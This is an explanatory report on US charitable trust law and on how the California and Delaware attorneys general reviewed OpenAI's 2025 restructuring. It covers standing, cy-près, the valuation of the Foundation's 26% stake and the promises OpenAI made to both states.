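# Charitable trust law and attorney general oversight of foundation-held AI equity

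## The law that binds a charity to its purpose, and who enforces it

Charitable trust law requires that property given for a public purpose, such as running a school or relieving poverty, be used for that purpose. In the United States it is mostly state law, and its main enforcer is the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The property may be land, cash, a hospital or shares in a company. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit corporation formed in Delaware and based in California, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company behind ChatGPT. The Foundation must use what it owns for the purpose in its charter.

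English courts of chancery began to enforce gifts for the poor and for churches in the fifteenth century. The Crown's attorney general at first sued only occasionally but gradually became the main guardian of charitable property. After independence, American courts at first refused to claim the same authority. In 1844 the US Supreme Court held, in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors*, that courts could enforce a charitable trust without any statute. This history comes from *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a chapter that two assistant attorneys general wrote for their profession's handbook. It gives the enforcers' own view, so it is a good guide to what they think they can do.

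### Trusts and nonprofit corporations

A person creates a charitable trust by showing an intention to devote property to a charitable purpose. Trustees hold legal title and must manage the property for that purpose alone. Private trusts work similarly, but a charitable trust serves the community rather than particular people, such as a grandchild, who can go to court if a trustee steals.

A nonprofit corporation is a legal person that owns its own property. It issues no stock and pays no dividends, though it may pay reasonable salaries. Its directors run it much as the directors of a business would, but to pursue the purpose stated in its founding document (the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, the articles in California). The Internal Revenue Service decides separately whether it is exempt from federal tax, and a corporation can be a charity under state law whatever its tax status.

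A charity that incorporates must still use its property for its charitable purpose. In California, the rules for charitable trusts ordinarily apply to charitable corporations too, as the Supreme Court of California held in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). The court reasoned that although directors don't hold title to the assets, only they administer them, and they do so as fiduciaries, meaning people who must act for someone else's benefit. In an older case that came before the same court, the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society had turned its property into $95,243.54 in cash and asked a court to supervise its dissolution. The attorney general intervened, arguing that the society held the money in trust. The trial court found that the society was a charitable corporation and was threatening to divert the assets to its own members.

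Delaware courts distinguish more sharply between charitable trusts and charitable corporations. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a family foundation, the Supreme Court of Delaware rejected the attorney general's argument that the two deserve the same standard because they serve the same end. The court reasoned that founders who choose between a trust and a corporation are also choosing between the strict rules of trust law and the more flexible rules of corporate law, and that judges should respect that choice.

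The difference matters most for self-dealing, a transaction in which the person in charge has a personal stake. A trustee who deals with the trust can generally defend the transaction only by showing that it was fair and that the beneficiaries consented after full disclosure. A court can approve on behalf of beneficiaries who cannot consent. The rule is easier on directors of a Delaware charity, who must either have independent directors approve the deal or prove to a court that it was entirely fair.

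### What directors owe

Carlson and Calder describe three duties of directors. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and make proper inquiries before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. The duty of obedience requires them to follow the law, the governing documents and the mission. Under the business judgment rule, courts uphold a decision, even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as the directors acted with ordinary prudence and reasonably believed that it served the corporation.

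*Oberly* applied these duties to a charity that owned shares. In 1985 the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit, held 15% of the company Alleghany, a stake that made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Fred Kirby presided over both boards. Federal tax law penalizes a private foundation that holds too much of one company, so the foundation had to dispose of most of the stake by 1986. It exchanged 1,118,826 Alleghany shares at market prices for 2,062,940 American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors personally held large blocks of Alleghany stock.

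Delaware's attorney general challenged the swap. Because every director had a conflict, the Supreme Court of Delaware required the directors to prove both fair dealing and a fair price, and found that they had. The foundation's lawyer had held out for a premium for more than a month while Alleghany's bankers demanded a discount, and any other buyer would probably have paid less than the market price. The attorney general argued that the foundation deserved a share of the $26 million in tax that Alleghany saved. The court replied that the fair price depended on what the stock was worth to the foundation, not to Alleghany.

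The court also excused the foundation's long reliance on a single stock because the stock had performed so well. That reasoning offers little help to a charity whose one big holding has fallen. The court saw no breach in Fred Kirby's use of the foundation's votes to elect himself to company boards, absent some threat or harm to the foundation.

This reasoning may not fully apply to a charity that controls an AI company. The Kirby Foundation's purposes were about as broad as charity itself, and it held its shares as an investment. The court described the foundation's business as holding securities and giving away the profits, so trading one portfolio for another did not affect its purpose. A charity that holds shares in order to steer a company, however, may give up its means of pursuing its purpose if it sells control. Even a fair price would not show that its directors had obeyed that purpose.

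### Who may sue

Under the common law, the attorney general enforces a charity's purpose. Shareholders who think a company's directors have betrayed it can often sue on its behalf, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are an indefinite class, none of whom can claim to speak for the rest. The attorney general's power comes from the English king's prerogative to defend subjects who could not defend themselves, known as *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). The king's law officers extended it to charities, and American attorneys general inherited it. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice described the state's attorney general as the representative of the OpenAI nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity".

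Attorneys general have limited authority over charities. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that restates the law in systematic form, has drafted a volume on charities, excerpted in The ALI Adviser. According to the draft, attorneys general are not fiduciaries of the charities they regulate and may not substitute their own judgment for the directors' on matters within the directors' discretion. Their formal power is to ask a court to act. Charitable assets also do not belong to the state. Evelyn Brody, a legal scholar, makes the related point that founders, funders and boards, not the state, choose whom a nonprofit serves.

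When Elon Musk, a large early donor to OpenAI, sued the organization, Brooklyn Law School professor Dana Brakman Reiser examined whether anyone should be able to bring such a suit. She argues that narrow standing (the right to bring a particular claim) protects charities. Otherwise, opponents of a controversial mission could drain a charity with nuisance suits, competitors could use litigation to extract value, and good directors would be harder to recruit. But she also acknowledges that attorneys general are short of resources and may be reluctant to fight several billionaires. Delaware's attorney general raised a similar concern in *Oberly*, arguing that beneficiaries should not have to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law nevertheless places the burden on that official.

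*Holt* is the leading California case on enforcing a charity's purpose when the attorney general will not act. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, a charitable corporation with more than $1.5 million in assets, had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopathy was then a distinct branch of medicine that had its own schools and emphasized manipulating muscles and bones. In 1961 a majority of the college's trustees resolved to drop "osteopathic" from its name and seek accreditation as an ordinary medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23, claiming that the change would divert the assets from their purpose.

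The attorney general opposed them. He told the court that he had reviewed the plan and concluded that it "would not be detrimental to the public interest". He also argued that only he could bring the case, and the trial court dismissed it.

The Supreme Court of California reversed. It held that state law required the attorney general to sue over departures from a charity's purpose but did not bar trustees from suing as well. The court reasoned that an attorney general may never hear of wrongdoing inside a charity, or may find it burdensome to sue unless the public harm is serious. Fellow trustees are best placed to notice wrongdoing, and the usual worry about harassing lawsuits hardly applies to them, since they are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. Their suits also don't reduce the attorney general's authority, because the attorney general must be a party to any such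 case. Justice McComb, the only dissenter, read the same statutes as giving the power to sue to the attorney general alone.

The court also said the attorney general had applied the wrong test, and this may be the more important part of the decision. He had asked whether the new medical school would be good for the public. But donors had given money for osteopathy, and the college could use it only for that, however worthy the alternative. The court did not decide whether the trustees had abandoned osteopathy, but it let the three plaintiffs go to trial on that question.

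Several kinds of people besides the attorney general may therefore be able to sue. Fellow directors have the strongest claim. In *Turner v. Victoria*, California's high court later had to decide whether directors keep that right after they lose their seats. The question arose under the statutes on breach of trust, removal of directors and self-dealing, according to a summary by the law firm GMSR. If losing a seat ended the suit, a board could defeat it by voting the plaintiff out. The court favored letting former directors continue. It reasoned, in a passage quoted in the Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Law*, that the opposite rule would discourage complaints and shift the whole burden to the attorney general. Delaware also lets ousted directors sue. In *Oberly*, though, the court considered only harm to the foundation and its beneficiaries and personal gain by the accused, and gave no weight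 to the ousted directors' sense of unfairness.

A relator is a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue in the attorney general's name. The three *Holt* trustees had no such permission. A relator suit helps when the attorney general agrees with a complaint and is willing to let someone else pursue it, but not when the attorney general opposes the suit. Sometimes the attorney general and a private party sue together. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case about who should control the medical charity Hughes founded, the plaintiffs were the state's attorney general and an administrator of Hughes's estate.

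Some courts also hear suits by people with a special interest in a trust that goes well beyond the general public's, such as someone entitled to get the property back if the charity fails. Carlson and Calder note that the latest Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law, accepts such suits as long as the attorney general joins the case.

Donors have little power to enforce a charity's purpose, because the property is no longer theirs once they have given it. According to Brakman Reiser, a gift agreement can reserve a donor's right to challenge how the charity uses that gift, but even then the donor cannot enforce the charity's overall mission. In *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026), a magistrate of the Delaware Court of Chancery repeated an older rule from *Wier* that neither a donor who has given up all interest in a fund nor the donor's heirs have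 standing to sue over its use.

### When a court may change the terms

Purposes wear out. A fund to cure a disease may outlive the disease, and the law has two doctrines for the problem. Cy-près (from the Norman French for "as near as possible") lets a court redirect charitable property to a new purpose. On Carlson and Calder's account, the court must find that:

1. the original purpose has become unlawful, contrary to public policy, impossible to achieve or wasteful; and
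2. the new purpose is as close to the original as possible.

In addition, courts have traditionally looked for a general charitable intent on the donor's part. If the donor cared only about the one failed project, the gift lapses. The doctrine also covers gifts to charitable corporations when the intended program no longer exists.

Deviation leaves the purpose alone and changes only how the charity pursues it: how many trustees there are, say, or what they may invest in. Under section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that 31 states and the District of Columbia had enacted in some version by 2018, a court must find that:

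1. circumstances have arisen that the trust's creator did not anticipate;
2. the change will further the trust's purpose; and
3. the change follows the creator's probable intention as far as practicable.

A court may also alter administrative terms that have become impracticable or wasteful or that impair the trust's administration.

Finding a better use for the money does not satisfy either test. The "wasteful" ground for cy-près is the most open to argument, since almost any old purpose looks wasteful next to a more urgent one, and later litigants have tried to exploit this. Under California's *Government Code section 12591*, a court has no jurisdiction to modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party.

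A corporation can also change course by amending its charter. Delaware's corporation statute, reproduced in the Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in DELAWARE*, lets a corporation change its purposes this way. In California, *Holt* suggests that property donors gave under the old purpose stays bound to that purpose even after such an amendment. A California charity can ask the attorney general in advance whether the office would oppose an amendment on that ground.

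### What an attorney general can do

California has the more complete set of statutes of the two states that matter here. The main one is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, or Supervision Act. In *Government Code section 12598*, the California Legislature gave the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the assets of charities, including "public benefit corporations". In this statute the phrase means a kind of nonprofit, whereas OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation in the Delaware sense, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit.

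Some states require charities to register because the common law gave attorneys general no routine way to learn what charities were doing. New Hampshire enacted the first registration and reporting law in 1943. Carlson and Calder counted only thirteen states that required charitable trusts to register in 2018. In the others, oversight starts with a complaint, a whistleblower or a news story. California's attorney general keeps a public file on each registered charity and may refuse, suspend or revoke a charity's registration if it breaks the Act.

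California's *Corporations Code section 5913* requires a nonprofit to notify the attorney general 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the deal is in the usual course of its activities or the attorney general waives the requirement. The California Attorney General's regulations, *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General*, set "substantially all" at 75% of the value of the charity's assets, by either book or market value. A charity cannot avoid giving notice by splitting one sale into several. The notice must include the material facts, including any known opposition. If an insider may profit, the charity must also give the price, the estimated market value and the alternatives the board considered.

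This is only a duty to notify. California's *Corporations Code section 5914* is stricter for nonprofit health facilities, which need the attorney general's written consent before they transfer a material amount of assets to a for-profit buyer. The 75% threshold is also high for a charity that owns a company. The charity could sell half its shares, and perhaps control with them, without crossing it. And when the company issues new shares to investors, the charity's stake shrinks even though the charity has arguably disposed of nothing.

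If something looks wrong, the attorney general can investigate, and state law lets them demand documents, call witnesses and issue subpoenas. Many cases end in a conversation or a negotiated settlement. A settlement is attractive because it can contain promises that no court would have ordered, but it leaves the legal question undecided. According to the American Law Institute's draft, attorneys general increasingly use such informal means to shape how charities govern themselves. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI is an example.

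Without an agreement, the attorney general can sue for an injunction or for the return of lost money. Under California's *Government Code section 12596*, the office has ten years from the date the claim arises, a long time for civil litigation, and it can sue people who aided the breach as well as the directors. If it wins, the court can make the defendants pay its reasonable legal fees and the cost of its auditors and experts. This eases the budget problem somewhat, but only after the office has taken on the case.

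Self-dealing claims have a much shorter deadline. Once a charity files a written notice with the attorney general setting out the material facts of the transaction and the director's interest in it, any action under the self-dealing statute must begin within two years. The statute provides no remedy if the attorney general or a court has approved the transaction. Directors therefore have good reason to disclose conflicts, and the attorney general to read the notices promptly.

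Removal of directors is the last resort, and judges are reluctant to order it. California's regulations list court removal for fraud among the proceedings that involve the attorney general, and many other states follow a model act under which the attorney general can ask a court to remove directors, appoint a receiver or dissolve the corporation. In *Oberly*, Fred Kirby had left required seats in the foundation's membership empty for eleven years and then secretly filled the membership with his wife and four children. The court agreed that the long vacancy violated the foundation's charter but refused to remove him, because nobody had proved that the foundation lost money or that he gained any.

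### Delaware's powers, and which state's law applies

Delaware has few statutes of this kind. The undated Urban Institute survey found no defined requirement that a charity notify the attorney general before it sells assets or amends its certificate. The attorney general's authority there comes mainly from court decisions. *Oberly* gave the attorney general the power and the duty to bring a conflicted transaction to court if it seems harmful to the charity and no independent committee has approved it. The court added that an attorney general who fails to challenge a deal effectively ratifies it on behalf of the beneficiaries.

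The Marks Foundation case is a typical example of charity oversight, in which the attorney general takes a position and the court decides. Stephen Marks, the foundation's only director, died in 2022, leaving nobody in charge. His widow gave away about $80,000 in the foundation's name, then asked the court to declare her its director as of the date of those gifts. Delaware's attorney general accepted her as director but objected to the backdating. A magistrate in the Delaware Court of Chancery recommended that the court deny the petition, and noted that someone with standing could ask it to appoint her in the normal way.

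When no filing prompts a review, the Delaware attorney general depends on other sources of information. The current attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI in October 2024 after news reports that the nonprofit planned to restructure.

A charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California answers to both states, on different grounds. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties to their corporation, a principle known as the internal affairs doctrine. California's authority comes from the charity's presence there. In *California § 12582.1* (1959), the California Legislature defined "charitable corporation" to include a similar corporation formed elsewhere that does business or holds property in the state for charitable purposes. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI asserts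 supervision over the nonprofit as a foreign corporation, meaning one formed outside California, and measures its directors' fiduciary duties by Delaware law.

California's 20-day notice rule sits in the part of the Corporations Code that governs the state's own nonprofits, so its application to a Delaware corporation is open to argument, unlike the Supervision Act's. A deeper tension exists between *Holt*, which applies trust rules to charitable corporations, and *Oberly*, which refuses to. If California's attorney general sued the directors of a Delaware charity over self-dealing, the directors would cite *Oberly* and ask for the corporate standard. The attorney general could reply that the case concerned charitable assets in California, which the charity must use for the purpose for which it received them. The 2025 agreement does not resolve the point, and the attorney general expressly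 reserved all rights when signing it.

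## The OpenAI restructuring: how two attorneys general reviewed it

In October 2025 OpenAI exchanged the old interests in its for-profit arm for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a step it calls its recapitalization. OpenAI could not safely close the deal while either attorney general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware or Rob Bonta of California, might sue to stop it. Their review took more than a year, and OpenAI changed the plan substantially during that time.

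### The structure before 2024

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. The original certificate of incorporation committed it to funding AI research and distributing the results for the public's benefit, and said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It also dedicated the nonprofit's property irrevocably to that purpose. In 2020 the nonprofit rewrote the purpose clause, dropping the open-source commitment and making its purpose to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Both versions of the clause appear in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

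Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, far less than the computing power for frontier AI would cost, so in 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which capped returns for investors and employees. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors that it might never make a profit and that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*. Microsoft, the largest investor, received a license to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI.

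The nonprofit held a small stake, which news reports in 2023 put at about 2%, and had the right to all profits above everyone else's caps. That right would pay nothing for years and might then pay an enormous amount. According to press accounts that the San Francisco Foundation cites, Microsoft was to take 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49% up to a cap that was apparently $92 billion.

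The nonprofit's control of OpenAI failed its first serious test in November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive threatened to move most of the staff to Microsoft, and the board quickly gave in. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board still had the legal power to fire a chief executive, but it had learned that using that power could leave the company without most of its staff.

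### The plan to remove nonprofit control

OpenAI's directors were weighing the restructuring under deadlines set by investors. Those who invested $6.6 billion in autumn 2024 could convert it into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank pledged $30 billion but could cut that by $10 billion if OpenAI had not become a for-profit company by the end of the year.

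Jennings wrote to OpenAI's lawyers on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published any plan, and asked to review the terms of any conversion before it closed. She wrote that the public had an interest in ensuring that charitable assets did not pass to private interests "without due consideration", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, responded that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive "full value for its current stake" in the for-profit.

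California's investigation started earlier, but Bonta said less about it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, first wrote to him about OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024, and he later said his investigation began around that spring. On 6 December, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin asked OpenAI how it intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit. The Markup (2025) reported that he cited the clauses in OpenAI's articles of incorporation that irrevocably dedicate its assets to charity.

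OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent advisers, and would hire staff to fund work in health care, education and science. Three days later, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings told the federal court hearing Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that she was examining whether the transaction was consistent with OpenAI's charitable purpose and its directors' duties, and had not reached a conclusion.

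In 2025, California Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced Assembly Bill 501, which would have restricted conversions like the one OpenAI planned. In April, amendments replaced the bill's entire text with provisions about aircraft liens, and the restriction never became law. That left the attorneys general and the courts to decide whether to restrict OpenAI's conversion.

### The petitions

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor groups petitioned Bonta to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) counted about 60 members, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, and described the petition as a formal step that obliged the attorney general to respond. The coalition no longer trusted OpenAI's nonprofit to protect the mission, so it wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of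 the nonprofit's assets and move them to charities independent of OpenAI. The coalition put those assets at up to $300 billion in the San Francisco Foundation's press release *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. That was the reported value of the whole company, including what investors and employees were entitled to, so the nonprofit's share must have been smaller.

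Two weeks later a second group sent both attorneys general Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and three Nobel laureates (Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz). Unlike the coalition, they wanted the nonprofit to keep control, with a stronger and more independent board.

They mainly argued that OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well for humanity, whoever builds it. They said no sale price could compensate for losing control of a leading AI developer, because that control serves the purpose in a way that money cannot. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which the Supreme Court of Delaware said that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its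 goals. They read the case to mean that a transaction that clearly threatens those goals does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors approve it.

The letter also addressed enforcement. The directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of a charity, owe the public no duty that an attorney general can enforce. Only shareholders can sue them for striking the wrong balance between profit and mission. Moving control from the nonprofit to the company would therefore have put AGI development largely outside charity law.

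### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

| Issue | The coalition | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 transfer | The nonprofit moved staff, work product and computing resources into a for-profit. This was lawful only because its board kept clear control. | The nonprofit received equity equal to the fair market value of what it transferred, based on an independent valuation. |
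| Diversion of assets | All the nonprofit's property is subject to a charitable trust, and its board has let private interests exploit it. | The charitable assets are mainly the nonprofit's equity, which nobody has diverted. Giving staff a financial interest attracts the talent the mission needs. |
| Control | The events of November 2023 showed that the board could not use its powers. | A majority-independent board controls OpenAI. Microsoft has no board seat and negotiates at arm's length. |
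| The 2020 change of purpose | Property that donors gave before the change remains bound to the old purpose, including open-source research. | No specific answer. |
| Federal tax exemption | A charity's earnings may not enrich private parties, and Microsoft's share of the profits does so. | Charities may work through for-profit subsidiaries, as the Mozilla Foundation does. The question is one for the Internal Revenue Service. |
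| The 1990s health conversions | California required nonprofit health providers that became companies to fund independent foundations at full value. | OpenAI's nonprofit is not converting, and those actions relied on a statute about health facilities. |
| Remedy | Stop the plan, value the assets and transfer them to independent charities. | There is no such plan to stop and no change of control to price. |

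The coalition had attacked a plan to end nonprofit control, and OpenAI's best answers depended on its recent announcement that it had dropped that plan. OpenAI's reply about its earlier conduct was weaker. *Holt* supports the coalition's view that donations stay bound to the purpose donors gave them for. But the open-source pledge applied only "when applicable", and early donations would be difficult to trace into today's products, so a court might find a breach in that earlier conduct but have little to order as a remedy.

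OpenAI also argued that it needed new capital. It said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure, and that companies with no charitable mission would overtake it if it could not raise enough money. The former employees had answered this argument in advance. They wrote that the nonprofit's board could already consider investors' interests when that helped the mission, and that the only new freedom it wanted was to consider them when that didn't help. The two sides disagreed about whether a better-funded OpenAI under weaker charitable control would do more for humanity than a poorer one under stronger control. Courts usually leave that kind of forecast to directors, which would have made a lawsuit risky for either attorney general.

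The lawyers declined to argue about the reach of Bonta's authority or which state's law applied, saying it would serve no purpose while the parties were cooperating. Those questions never came before a judge in the review.

### The revised plan and the two non-objections

The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also credited its talks with the two offices, along with advice from civic leaders. The threat of a takeover may have influenced the decision too. Musk's investor group had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February, and the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover. Keeping the nonprofit in charge also protected existing management from unwelcome buyers.

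The May plan kept control with the nonprofit but removed the caps on investors' profits, so the dispute shifted toward what the nonprofit should receive for the profits it was giving up. On 11 September 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would hold a stake worth $100 billion. The next day, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject the arrangement. If they allowed it, the group argued, the shares should go to new, independent charities, because it thought a nonprofit that had failed to control the company would end up serving as its corporate foundation.

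The attorneys general also considered safety in their review. In early September they wrote jointly to OpenAI about a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that had each followed long conversations with ChatGPT. They said neither the company nor the industry was where it needed to be on safety.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed its memorandum of understanding on 27 October, and the next day Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection and OpenAI closed the deal, 18 days after the first notice. California's asset-sale statute requires 20 days' notice where it applies, but Bonta could waive the period, and his staff had known about the plan for much longer. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

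The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the transaction in return for conditions on control, safety and reporting, but neither formally approved it. The lack of formal approval matters more in California, where the attorney general made his position contingent on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. A later challenge to the exchange itself would be harder in Delaware, because *Oberly* treats an attorney general's failure to object as ratification.

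Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaigners who had organized the former employees' letter, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. The old structure let the nonprofit manage the whole business. Now the nonprofit chooses the company's directors and can overrule the company on safety and security, but on most other questions the directors may weigh the mission against profit. The nonprofit has also lost its right to govern AGI, since Microsoft's license now covers AGI as well.

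### What the Foundation received

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company's shares. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. Both dollar figures imply a total value of $500 billion.

The nonprofit's 26% stake was much larger than the one OpenAI had reportedly first considered. In January 2025 press reports put the proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated was either 9% or 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. By September the proposed stake was $100 billion, or about 20% of an estimated $500 billion. The increase came while Jennings was pressing for fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, so it is reasonable to give her office some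 credit. But the company's value was also rising quickly over the same months, and no public document shows how the parties settled on 26%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that mark. Starting from $500 billion, a tenfold rise would mean a company worth about $5 trillion, not counting any new shares it issues. The warrant partly replaces the old claim on extreme profits, but it pays only above that threshold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation, whose committee can halt unsafe releases, a reason to prefer fast growth.

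### Was it a fair price?

In its reply to the coalition, OpenAI had described the nonprofit's charitable assets as mainly its "capped and residual equity stakes". The residual stake was the right to profits above the caps, and the recapitalization ended that right. By OpenAI's account, then, the charity gave up one of its main assets, and its directors had to get adequate value in return.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the caps. Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for its owners, and let *C* be the most that everyone except the nonprofit could have received under the old structure. Once *V* exceeded *C*, the nonprofit stood to get *V* − *C*. It now gets 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when

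*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, so *V* = *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*.

If the caps added up to $370 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the break-even value would be $370 billion / 0.74 = $500 billion, which was the company's value at closing.

| Total value *V* | Old share (*V* − *C*) | New share (26% of *V*) |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | nothing | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
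| $1 trillion | $630 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.63 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI disappoints and much worse if it succeeds on the scale its founders imagined. A higher *C* raises the break-even point. If the caps totaled $1 trillion, the Foundation would be better off with its 26% until *V* reached about $1.35 trillion.

Uncertainty makes the old claim more valuable than a single row of the table suggests. Suppose the caps are again $370 billion, and OpenAI is equally likely to end up worth $100 billion or $900 billion, so the average is still $500 billion. The old claim would pay nothing at the lower value and $530 billion at the higher one, for an average of $265 billion, while 26% of the shares would be worth an average of $130 billion. To value the old claim fairly, an appraiser would have to assign probabilities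 to the whole range of outcomes, including very large ones.

The example leaves out the warrant and the timing of payments, both of which favor the new deal. The warrant would add to the Foundation's share in the last row if the company's value kept rising past $5 trillion. As for timing, OpenAI's internal projections showed no profit before 2029, and the nonprofit's above-cap profits would have come last, whereas shares can raise money much sooner. The example also assumes that *V* is the same under both structures. If investors would have refused to fund the old one, 26% of a well-funded company could be worth more than everything above the caps of a struggling one.

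Other omissions make the restructuring look better for the nonprofit. The example doesn't account for new share issues, which will dilute the 26%, for the value of the management control that the nonprofit lost, or for the nonprofit's own small stake under the old structure. Most importantly, OpenAI has not disclosed the true caps, so nobody outside the negotiations can replace *C* with the actual figure.

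Microsoft's side of the exchange offers a rough check. If press reports of the cap were right, Microsoft traded a claim on at most $92 billion of future profit for shares that were immediately worth $135 billion and could rise without limit. It also gave up other things, including its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the press accounts may have left out some terms. Still, any value Microsoft gained above its cap would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit.

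Public Citizen instead proposed that OpenAI pay the nonprofit at least the amount that removing the caps would add to the company's value, a sum it thought might exceed $100 billion. That measures what investors gained from the change. Under *Oberly*, however, the relevant value is the asset's worth to the charity, so a Delaware judge would probably have started from the value of the nonprofit's old claim.

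### Who checked the price

Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as its financial adviser, as well as independent counsel. This was a real check on OpenAI's figures, and a state office with a small charity staff could hardly have valued such a company alone. But Jennings announced the result without giving a valuation or Moelis's conclusions, so the public doesn't know what value the bank put on the old claim, or whether it considered 26% generous, adequate or barely defensible.

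California relied more openly on OpenAI. In the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed, the attorney general accepts OpenAI's representation that the recapitalization is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and records that he is relying solely on information and statements from OpenAI. His office also had advisers, but the agreement contains no independent finding on price. He has grounds to reopen the matter if OpenAI misled him, but would have a much weaker case if OpenAI reported its figures honestly and used assumptions that favored investors.

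OpenAI's board had independent financial advisers too, and approved the terms unanimously. But seven of the Foundation's eight directors also joined the company's board. A critic could argue that they were on both sides of the bargain, though serving on two related boards is a weaker conflict than the large personal shareholdings in *Oberly*. None of the valuations that the directors or the two states relied on has become public. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose the economics of the warrant.

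The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 later gave part of the answer, valuing its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, shares accounted for $140.2 billion and rights to shares, presumably the warrant, for $26.8 billion. If so, the warrant made up about 16% of the total, a substantial addition to the stake OpenAI had announced. Judging whether the exchange was fair would also require an October 2025 valuation of the profits above the caps that the nonprofit gave up.

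## What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI made about 20 promises about control, safety, independent directors, resources and supervision so that the two attorneys general would not object to its restructuring. The fullest public text is the memorandum of understanding (MOU) that the California Attorney General (2025) signed. Delaware's Statement of No Objection covers almost the same promises, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026). Only the California MOU includes a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state and an acknowledgment that the Foundation holds charitable assets there.

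### A contract, not a court order

Only the attorney general and the Foundation are parties to the MOU, although many of the promises concern what the company will do. If the company failed to publish a report, for example, the attorney general would probably have to sue the Foundation for not making it comply. Such a suit could work because the Foundation chooses the company's directors. The Foundation's signatory was a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, part of the business that the Foundation is meant to oversee.

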